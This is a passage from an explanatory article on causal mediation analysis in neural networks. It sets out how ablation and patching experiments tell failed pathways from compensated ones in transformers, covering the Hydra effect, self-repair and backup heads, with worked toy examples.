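# Mediation analysis in neural networks: telling a failed pathway from a compensated one

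## Why removing a component may leave the output unchanged

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In a neural network, the cause is the input, the outcome is the output, and the mediator is an internal part such as a neuron, a layer, or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one word of a text to another). Here, "component" means any part whose output a researcher can read and replace. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) equate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, with drawing causal graphs of what mediates what.

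The basic experiment is to remove or alter one component, keep the input the same, and see how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the component evidently matters to it, but a component often matters even when the output hardly changes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification. The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and others can take over if those heads are removed. A head may seem responsible for the answer because its output, translated into the model's vocabulary, is "Mary". But if a researcher removes that head, the model may still answer "Mary" with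 nearly the same confidence.

The puzzle appears in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested every layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts (one asks which sport Honus Wagner played). They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer, and how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The fall should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts the fall was smaller, and except in the late layers the two measures correlated poorly. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same kind of gap for single attention heads on ordinary text.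 They give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but whose removal lowers that score by only 0.2, so changes elsewhere in the model must make up the other 0.3.

A small drop can have two different causes. The first is a failed pathway, where the component's signal was not reaching the output even before the removal. The component may do the same thing whichever names are in the prompt, so swapping in its value from another prompt makes no difference. Or nothing later in the model may use what the component writes. For example, a head might write "Mary" at the position of the word "store", but the model makes its prediction at the last word, so the name can't affect the prediction unless a later head copies it from "store". The second cause is compensation, where the signal did reach the output but other parts of the model offset its loss.

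A researcher who mistakes compensation for a failed pathway will leave an important component out of the explanation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant, and suggest that removing a more important component is more likely to cause little visible damage. The opposite mistake is to credit a component that the model does not use. For example, a researcher might decode "Mary" from a head, see no drop when the head is removed, and attribute this to compensation even though the model never used the pathway. Explaining null results this way would protect any hypothesis about a component from being refuted by ablation. Both mistakes can affect other research that relies on ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that circuit discovery (the search for the small set of components behind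 a behaviour) infers what components do from the effects of removing them. Tests of whether a model has really unlearned something do the same.

### The residual stream and the logits

Nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of current language models, and the way a transformer assembles its output explains why the puzzle arises. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector. Every layer then adds to that vector. Write $z^{l}$ for the vector at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ for what the attention heads of that layer add, and $m^{l}$ for what its MLP adds, the MLP being a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Then

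$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds a term, so the final vector is the token's embedding plus one contribution from each head and MLP.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, while a single head works in a small subspace of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Two components can therefore write to the same stream without interacting, which is one way for a pathway to fail. Information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading in a signal and writing out its negative. Deletion doesn't fit neatly into either category, failed or compensated. The signal does not arrive, but only because another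 component cancels it, and removing the first component also ends the cancelling.

At the last position, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For the Mary and John task, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It compares the two names without measuring how likely the model is to predict a name at all. Wang and colleagues report a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, though its average probability was only 49%.

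Normalisation can offset part of the loss from removing a component, even if no other head or neuron changes what it does. It divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Without that division, the logits would be a sum of the components' contributions. A component usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor and scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10 and a researcher removes a head that contributes 0.5. If the divisor falls by about 2%, the logit drops by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where nothing except the normalisation comes after the head. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor fell about 91% of the time when they replaced the head's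 output with its output on unrelated text, and every time when they set the output to zero.

Removing a component subtracts its term from the sum that makes up the residual stream, but it also changes the terms that later layers add, because each layer computes its term from the current stream. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains this using the example of adding a vector at some layer. The later stream does not equal the old stream plus that vector, because each later MLP and attention layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. After a removal, these changes in later layers can reduce the loss or make it worse.

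A head that writes towards "Mary" at the last position adds directly to the logit for "Mary". If removing the head lowers that logit by less than the head contributed, another term in the sum or the normalization divisor must have changed. This inference does not hold for a head that writes at an earlier position, or for one considered important only because a researcher can decode the name from it. For those heads, a failed pathway remains possible.

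### Intervening on a network

Researchers who study mediation in medicine or economics have to guess at the causal structure and can seldom intervene on the mediator at will. As McGrath and colleagues observe, the situation is almost the reverse in a neural network, where the computation graph is the causal graph. A known function computes each activation from earlier variables, and an intervention replaces that function with a constant and recomputes the later variables that depend on it. Researchers can read every value and combine as many interventions as they like, but they don't know what the many variables mean. The difficulty is therefore choosing which of the many possible experiments separates one explanation from the other, rather than a lack of data.

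The most common experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice but a poor one, because later components may depend on the average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used the component's mean output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They averaged separately within each sentence template, which kept grammatical information but removed information about which name was repeated. A third choice is the component's output on a single other prompt.

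In patching, also known as an interchange intervention, the researcher deliberately picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and copies a component's output from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the advantage over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component may disturb the model because the component tracks the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that a place name comes next. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed.

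By convention, the clean input is the prompt on which the behaviour occurs, and the corrupted input is a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information. Copying a component's values from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying its clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

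The result also depends on the choice of corrupted input. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. This changes the value of a component that tracks which name is repeated, but not the value of one that tracks only whether any name is repeated. Patching the second component will therefore do nothing, however much the model relies on it. Its value would change if the corrupted prompt used three different names, so the null result comes from the pair of prompts and should not be reported as a property of the component.

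Researchers also use patching to test whole explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of when a small, readable causal model faithfully simplifies a network. For the Mary and John task, such a high-level model might have one variable for the repeated name and a rule that outputs the other name. To test it, a researcher pairs the variable with a component of the network, then runs both the model and the network on one prompt, with the variable and the component set to the values they take on a second prompt. If the pairing is right, the two answers should agree. The share of cases in which they do is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and it measures how good the simplification is. When other components compensate for the patch, the network keeps its old answer where the high-level model predicts a new one. This lowers the accuracy,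 even though the hypothesis may have been right about what the component carried.

### Three views of compensation

There is little doubt that networks reorganise after an intervention. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)*, which presents a method for finding components that become important once a given set is removed, lists several sources of this change: stand-in heads, heads that suppress the word the model is about to predict, neurons that stop erasing, and the normalisation step. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens. McGrath and colleagues propose, for attention layers, that later components take over the work of the removed component. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components already opposed it in the intact model, and that removing it merely releases them.

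A toy example from McGrath and colleagues shows the difference between takeover and erasure. The output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$. In a takeover, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, at $u$ in the takeover and at 0 in erasure. The change in $y$ therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but the value of $f$ before the removal can, because it is 0 in the takeover and $-u$ in erasure.

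The third view is that there may be no fact about the single component to recover. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a head's noising score generally includes a term for how the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Part of the head's apparent importance or unimportance is therefore a property of the head and the rest of the model together.

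## Total, direct and indirect effects, and what each pattern means

The evidence for any of these views comes from measuring how much the output changes when a component changes, and how much of that change travels by one route rather than another. The definitions of these effects come from epidemiology and statistics. Researchers adapted them to neural networks in two different ways but used the same terms for both, so the "direct effect" in one paper can exclude exactly what another paper means by the term.

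### Definitions from medicine

James Robins and Sander Greenland gave the central definition in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains it with an imagined trial of an anti-smoking programme, in which everyone in the treated group quits smoking and nobody in the other group does. Doctors check each person for high blood pressure after one year and count heart attacks after two years. If the programme reduces both, the question is how much of the protection against heart attacks comes by some route other than blood pressure.

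Write $X$ for the treatment (1 if given, 0 if not), $M(x)$ for the blood pressure a person would have under treatment $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the outcome under treatment $x$ and blood pressure $m$. The total effect of the treatment is $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$. Robins and Greenland split it by imagining a mixed case, in which a person receives the treatment but keeps the blood pressure they would have had without it:

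$$Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) = \underbrace{Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))}_{\text{pure direct effect}} + \underbrace{Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))}_{\text{total indirect effect}}.$$

The split is always exact, because the mixed term $Y(1, M(0))$ appears once with each sign.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) renamed the pure direct effect the natural direct effect and gave the indirect effect its own definition. A researcher can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator fixed, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. Pearl's solution is to withhold the treatment and give the person the mediator value that the treatment would have produced. The natural indirect effect is therefore $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$. It differs from Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect only in keeping the treatment off, rather than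 on, while the mediator changes.

That difference matters whenever treatment and mediator work in combination. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing, and score recovery as 1. The total effect of treatment is then 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because treatment without aspirin fails, and the natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin without treatment fails. The two parts add up to nothing although the patient recovers. Pearl's general rule replaces the sum with

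$$\text{total}(0 \to 1) = \text{direct}(0 \to 1) - \text{indirect}(1 \to 0),$$

where the last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. For this patient it is $-1$: taking the aspirin away from someone under treatment undoes the recovery. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the rule turns into simple addition. In a nonlinear model it need not, and a gap between the total effect and the sum of its parts is a sign that the two routes interact. It is no evidence of compensation, since nothing in this patient compensates for anything.

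The example also shows that a direct effect depends on where the mediator is held. With no aspirin, which is the patient's untreated level, the treatment has no direct effect, but with a full dose it has a direct effect of 1. Pearl calls a direct effect "natural" when the mediator is held at the level it would have taken by itself, and "controlled" when the researcher chooses the level. Robins's early work contains another notion of direct effect, which considers only people whose mediator would be the same with or without treatment. This effect is undefined if the treatment shifts everyone's mediator, as can easily happen when the mediator is continuous. Activations in a network are continuous, so this notion is of little use there.

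Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Robins and Greenland pointed out that a researcher would have to test the same people with and without treatment to learn which mediator value to hold, and that randomising two separate groups cannot replace this. Medical researchers therefore assume independence between outcomes that nobody could observe together. In a network, the mixed case, which combines the input from one condition with the mediator value from the other, is an ordinary patching experiment.

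### The component as mediator

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought these definitions to language models, using them to study gender bias. Mueller and colleagues credit the paper with making causal methods more popular in interpretability. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Vig and colleagues took the ratio of "he" to "she", about 0.14, as their outcome $y$. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

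The cause in this design is a change to the input, from "nurse" to "man", and the mediator $z$ is a neuron or an attention head. Changing the word and letting the whole model respond raises the ratio to about 13.1. Since the ratios vary greatly from one sentence to the next, Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportion of the original ratio, which makes the total effect in this example about 92.6. The two partial effects come from mixed runs:

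$$\text{natural direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{natural indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

For the direct effect, the model runs on "man" while the chosen neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, the model runs on "nurse" and only the neuron takes its "man" value. If "nurse" is the clean prompt, this run is a noising experiment. The reverse experiment, denoising, runs the model on "man" and restores the neuron's "nurse" value. The resulting change in output corresponds to the total indirect effect of Robins and Greenland with its sign reversed. If the two experiments do not change the output by equal and opposite amounts, the neuron's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

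Vig and colleagues found that a few components accounted for most of the indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 attention heads together matched the effect of changing all 144. Most heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect, so some routes worked against others. They also compared the effect of changing all heads at once with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, so they concluded that the heads worked mostly independently. Strong compensation among heads would normally make this difference larger, because other heads could compensate for a head changed alone, but none could if all were changed together.

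They also report that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they call surprising in a nonlinear model. This held in the three model families they tested that predict the next word, and less well in models trained to fill in masked words. It suggests that the kind of interaction in Pearl's aspirin example was small for this behaviour. The finding covers only gender bias in a few models, so we can't assume that direct and indirect effects add up to the total elsewhere.

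### The component as cause

McGrath and colleagues make the component the treatment $X$, whereas Vig's design makes it the mediator $M$. They keep the input the same, change the component itself, and treat all the later parts of the network as mediators. The total effect is the change in the output when those later parts can respond, and the direct effect is the change in the output when they are prevented from responding.

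The meaning of "large direct effect" in a paper depends on whether the paper treats the component as the mediator or the cause. Suppose one head at the last position is the only route by which the name "Mary" reaches the output, and it writes straight to the logits. If the head is the mediator, the effect of changing the names in the prompt is entirely indirect, because all of it passes through the head. If the head is the cause, its effect is entirely direct, because no later component carries any of it.

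The two designs share an experiment under different names. Mueller and colleagues define a component's indirect effect as the output on a prompt minus the output on the same prompt with the component set to another value. McGrath and colleagues call the same quantity, with the opposite sign, the total effect. Geiger and colleagues agree with Mueller and colleagues' usage, treating mediation as abstraction by a three-variable chain with the mediator in the middle.

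| What changes | What stays fixed | Name with the component as mediator | Name with the component as cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Nothing | Total effect | None |
| The input | The component | Natural direct effect | None |
| The component | The input | Natural indirect effect | Total effect |
| The component | The input and all other components | None | Direct effect |
| The later components, to their ablated-run values | The input and the component | None | Indirect effect |

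Research on compensation mostly uses the right-hand column, because the question is how later components respond. In the mediator design, the natural indirect effect already includes their response. A component whose loss the model fully compensates for therefore has an indirect effect of zero, the same as a component the model never used.

### Formulas for a transformer

Let $u$ be the prompt, $Z$ the component, $z'$ its replacement value, and $Y$ the logit of the answer. The notation $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$ means that the researcher overrides $Z$ with $z'$ whatever the network would have computed. Then

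$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u),$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u),$$

where $M$ stands for every other component and $m(u)$ for the values those components have in the intact run on the same prompt. Holding a later component at its intact value in this way is called freezing, and the direct effect freezes all of them. In Pearl's terms it is a natural direct effect, because each component stays at the level it reached by itself.

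A researcher can also freeze some later components and let others respond. Pearl's paper uses this approach to define a path-specific effect, which is the influence that travels along one chosen path. To measure it, he changes the input to each step on the path and feeds the original values into every step off it. Two components that read the same signal can therefore receive different versions of it in a single run. The method is useful when a researcher suspects that one head is compensating and wants to know what the output would be without its response.

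In a transformer nobody has to run the fully frozen experiment, because the architecture makes the direct effect easy to calculate. Leaving out the token's embedding, which no ablation changes, McGrath and colleagues write the logits as

$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{j} \left( a^{j} + m^{j} \right) G\, W_U .$$

Here $a^{j}$ and $m^{j}$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP at layer $j$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. $G$ is a fixed set of scaling weights, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation divisor, the root mean square of the entries of the final vector. Now replace one attention output $a^{l}$ with $\tilde{a}^{l}$ and freeze everything else, including $\sigma$. All the other terms are the same before and after, so they drop out of the difference:

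$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\tilde{a}^{l} - a^{l}}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U ,$$

read at the entry for the answer token. If the replacement is zero, this is minus the number that results from passing the component's own output through the unembedding. Reading a head's output in the model's vocabulary, with the divisor held fixed, therefore measures its direct effect. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the formula has an extra term for whatever the replacement itself adds to the answer. McGrath and colleagues, who drew replacements from 15 other prompts, regard this term as typically negligible, since a replacement that still promoted the answer would hardly be an ablation.

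The calculation is arithmetically exact, but it covers only what a component writes directly to the output. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because an attention head must first carry its signal to the last position. Ahmad and colleagues add that this method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the unembedding. They say this is why every compensating component found in earlier studies lies in a late layer.

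The compensatory effect measures the response that the direct effect excludes. Write $c(\cdot)$ for what a layer contributes to the answer's logit, read through the unembedding, and let $\Delta c$ be its contribution after the ablation minus its contribution before. If the researcher ablates the attention layer at layer $k$, then

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l = k+1}^{L} \Delta c(a^{l}) + \sum_{l = k}^{L} \Delta c(m^{l}),$$

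where $L$ is the last layer. The MLP sum starts one step earlier than the attention sum because, in the model that McGrath and colleagues used, the MLP of a layer comes after its attention heads.

These three quantities fit together. After an ablation the component's own term in the sum changes by the direct effect, and the later terms change by the compensatory effect. The earlier terms do not change, since nothing flows backwards. As long as $\sigma$ stays fixed,

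$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \mathrm{CE}.$$

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Removal therefore has a direct effect of $-0.5$ and a total effect of $-0.2$. The difference of $+0.3$ is the compensatory effect together with any change in the divisor. Later components offset the loss when the direct and compensatory effects have opposite signs, as they do here. If the signs are the same, the later components depended on the removed one, so its removal impairs them too.

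The direct and compensatory effects add up to the total effect here because the network combines the component's own contribution with those of the later layers only at the end, by adding them. This holds even though the later layers are nonlinear and their contributions may depend on the ablated component in any way. The effects didn't add up for Pearl's patient because the treatment and the aspirin in effect multiplied each other. Normalisation causes the same problem in a transformer, since it divides the sum by a number that depends on every term in it. If that divisor can change, the effect of the component's own contribution depends on what the later layers have written, and the direct and compensatory effects no longer add up to the total effect.

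### Four toy networks

A network with two terms is enough to show which measurement separates which cases. Let the output be

$$Y = wZ + R(Z),$$

where $Z$ is the component, $w$ is the strength of its direct route to the output, and $R$ is the contribution of everything that comes after it. In the intact network $Z = 1$, and the ablation sets it to 0. The direct effect is then $-w$, and the compensatory effect is $R(0) - R(1)$.

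| Network | $w$ | $R(Z)$ | Output before and after | Total | Direct | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed path | 0 | 2 | 2 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 2 | $1 - 2Z$ | 1 → 1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Backup | 2 | 2 if $Z < 0.25$, otherwise 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cascade | 2 | $Z$ | 3 → 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

In the failed path, no later part uses the component's value, so the component has no route to the output. In the counterweight network, a later part always subtracts twice the component's value, and that part's contribution changes from $-1$ to $+1$ when the component is ablated. The backup contributes nothing while the component is active and supplies the missing 2 when the component's value falls below a threshold. In the cascade, a later part passes on the component's signal, so the ablation removes both the component's own contribution and the later part's.

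The total effect is a drop of 3 in the cascade and zero in the other three networks. Measuring the direct effect as well distinguishes the failed path, where the component wrote nothing to the output. The counterweight and the backup have the same total and direct effects, and computing the compensatory effect cannot distinguish them because it is the difference between those two effects.

The value of $R$ before the ablation does not reliably distinguish a counterweight from a backup. It did in the toy example from McGrath and colleagues, where erasure was active in the intact network and takeover was not, and here too the counterweight starts at $-1$ and the backup at 0. But this difference depends on a constant. A counterweight with $R = 2 - 2Z$ also contributes 0 in the intact network and 2 after the ablation, just like the backup, although it responds to every small change in $Z$ and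 the backup does not. An experimenter can tell them apart by setting $Z$ to an intermediate value. At $Z = 0.5$, the direct loss is 1 in both networks. The counterweight makes up all of it, so the output does not change. The backup does nothing, because 0.5 is above its threshold, and the output falls from 2 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues note more generally that a deletion tests only one value, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion.

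A row of three zeros does not always mean that the pathway failed. Suppose the component has no direct route and two later parts read it, one contributing $2Z$ and the other $2 - 2Z$. The output is 2 before and after the ablation. The direct effect is 0, and the compensatory effect is also 0 because the two responses, $-2$ and $+2$, cancel in the sum. These are the same readings a failed pathway gives, but here the signal did travel and the second part offset its loss. Concluding that a pathway failed therefore requires examining the change in each later contribution separately. Freezing would also reveal the compensation. If the second part is held at its intact value of 0, removing the component lowers the output from 2 to 0. The risk of misreading the zeros is greatest for components at earlier positions in the text, which have no direct effect to begin with.

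All three effects can also be zero because of the choice of replacement. If the component in the cascade has the value 1 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, patching it from one to the other changes nothing, so every effect is 0, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3. The path from the input through the component has failed because the input does not change the component, while the path from the component to the output is intact. Only the mediator design tests the first path, and a zero ablation tests only the second. A claim that a pathway failed should therefore specify which part failed.

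The opposite pattern, a large total effect with no direct effect, is common. It means that the component affects the output only through later parts that use its signal ($w = 0$ with $R = Z$ in the toy notation). McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of their model, while the effects of the last layers were almost entirely direct.

### Opposing paths in statistics

Statisticians had met the cancelling pattern long before, under the names inconsistent mediation and suppression. In a classic case from 1976 that Pearl retells, doctors suspected that a birth-control pill caused thrombosis, a clotting disorder. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. A study that compared only overall thrombosis rates could find no difference and miss both effects. Pearl cares about the direct effect because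 it reflects a stable biological relation, while the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. Similarly, the direct effect of an ablation depends on what the component writes, while the total effect also depends on which other parts of the network are there to respond.

Direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel in real data. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, one measure of the parents had a direct effect of $-0.18$ on a measure of their children and an indirect effect of $+0.20$. The indirect effect was statistically significant, but the total effect, 0.02, was not. Mediation can therefore occur without a detectable total effect. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes* describes a genetic example. Variants of one gene were clearly associated with the level of a blood protein, serum amyloid A, and higher levels of that protein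 were associated with higher levels of a second protein. The variants' total effects on the second protein were close to zero (between $-0.006$ and 0.054) and not significant, because the direct effects were about as large as the mediated ones and opposite in sign.

The share of the total effect that passes through the mediator is a popular summary, but it makes sense only when the routes mostly change the output in the same direction. If the total effect is 0.02 and the indirect effect is 0.20, the share is 1,000%. If the total effect is exactly zero, as it would be for the counterweight and backup networks, the share is undefined.

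Two indirect effects can also oppose each other. *How do core personality traits influence short video dependence* reports one path that raised students' dependence on short videos, through the fear of missing out, and another that lowered it, through their belief in their own abilities. This is like the toy network, where two later parts read the component and their effects cancel. A network with hundreds of later components has far more routes that could oppose each other than a survey with three or four mediators.

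The statistical cases are weaker evidence than ablations in that unrecorded variables could explain their results. *Sense of purpose and internet gaming disorder symptoms among college students* found a negative total association between the two variables in its title, a negative indirect path through self-control, and a small positive direct coefficient. The study warns against concluding that a sense of purpose increases gaming problems, because the positive coefficient might come from measurement flaws or unrecorded variables, and because opposite signs do not identify a mechanism by themselves. In a network, the researcher sets the component's value and can rule out unrecorded variables. Opposite signs still do not identify the mechanism, since they fit a counterweight and a backup equally well.

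The analogy fits the counterweight network but not the backup. The standard statistical model treats every path as linear, with a fixed coefficient that always applies. A direct coefficient of 2 and an indirect one of $-2$ describe the counterweight network exactly, apart from a constant, but no pair of coefficients describes the backup. If the component's value varied between 0.25 and 1 in ordinary use, the backup would contribute nothing, and a regression on those data would find no opposing path. The backup's contribution would appear only when an intervention pushed the component below that range.

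## The view that other components take over after a removal

McGrath and colleagues named their finding the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. On their account, when an attention layer is removed, a later attention layer does more of the same work. This account combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that later components offset the loss, which would rule out a failed pathway. The second is that they do so by taking on work they were not doing in the intact model.

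### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied factual prompts in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Ablating a layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after each ablation. The drop in the output gives only the sum of the changes, but comparing the contributions before and after shows which layers changed and by how much.

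They took the replacement values from the layer's outputs on other prompts because a network trained without dropout (the random switching-off of parts during training) has never run with a layer that outputs zero. They averaged the effects of 15 such values, whereas mean ablation inserts a single average value and measures one effect. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's contribution down to about zero, but individual replacements varied too much for a single one to be reliable.

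In the study's examples, which include an ablation of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence for a takeover, because a general disturbance or a rescaling of the whole residual stream should have changed many layers.

In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This is a partial version of the erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy example. In Rushing and Nanda's numerical example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that reads its output adds $-0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the $-0.7x$, so the later component offsets 70% of the loss without doing anything new, and the logit falls by only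 $0.3x$.

McGrath and colleagues considered these examples largely anecdotal, so they repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt. For each ablated attention layer, they fitted a straight line relating its direct effect to the compensatory effect in later layers. The fit was good only in the middle of the network and was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Beyond layer 13 the slope was always below one, so compensation was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.3.

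These figures are strong evidence for compensation but weaker evidence for takeover. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was ablated, and MLPs accounted for more when a late layer was ablated. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The 92% therefore mostly reflects a weakening of opposition that already existed. The evidence that another layer takes over comes from the increased effects of attention layers after ablations of earlier layers, where the relation was less regular.

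Compensation also occurs when single heads are removed instead of whole layers, and on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda found it for many heads in the later layers of several model families, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, although they had expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues had obtained. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model gave the correct word a higher score without the head.

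McGrath and colleagues also leave open how much layer 20 takes over. They measured only its direct contribution to the answer. The ablated layer may also have produced information that later layers use, and layer 20 may or may not replace that too. They suggest ablating several layers at once to find out.

### Why training might produce backups

A backup protects the model against a failure that never happens in ordinary use, so it looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues, who had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout was responsible, since a network trained with it can't rely on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without any form of dropout, which shows that compensation can arise without it. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still increase compensation in models that use it. *Neuroplasticity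 and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, as GPT-2 small was trained further on the Mary and John task, compensation for one of its name-copying heads grew steadily and then shifted abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit both contributed, but does not test this.

McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture they call natural dropout. Training adjusts all the weights at once, which might occasionally break a component. A network in which other components could do the same work would lose less performance when this happened, so training might favour such networks even though the spare capacity has no use after training. They present no evidence that components do break this way. They also mention that others have suggested superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, as an explanation.

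Natural dropout might explain why another attention layer can compensate, but it doesn't explain why late MLPs lower the answer's logit when nothing has failed. Such opposition seems to be common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the outputs of adjacent layers point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$, while those of layers further apart do not on average oppose each other. The paper suggests that a layer may erase information because it was useful only briefly or to make room for something else. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), Patrawala and colleagues (2025) found that such opposition emerges during training and that a layer's correction grows with the size of the previous layer's output. These measurements are of whole layer outputs, not the logit of one answer, so they support erasure in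 general but don't show that it accounts for the compensation in Chinchilla.

Rushing and Nanda explain takeover without assuming failures during training. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer acts to reduce its error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, such as copying a name. The first head to read the signal that a name is needed copies the name and writes a signal that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the first signal remains in the stream, and a later head that can copy names does so.

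Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this hypothesis. The backup heads from the Mary and John task also copy names in other texts, with no components removed. They start copying in the original task too if they receive the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally receive. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda also found a head that contributes less to the answer when they add its own output to its input, as if that output signaled that the task was done. However, some heads do not fit the hypothesis. Other components did not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as an anecdotal impression. They also doubt that later layers could easily repeat computations that require several heads in sequence.

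### Conditional co-ablation

The per-layer records in Chinchilla show which layers contribute more after an ablation. Conditional co-ablation, the method introduced in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, is used to find which components the model comes to depend on. The researcher chooses a primary set $S$ of components whose loss might be compensated for, then ablates each other candidate component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing $S$.

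Write $z_0$ for the intact model's logits and $z_A$ for its logits after ablating a set $A$. The candidate's two effects are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

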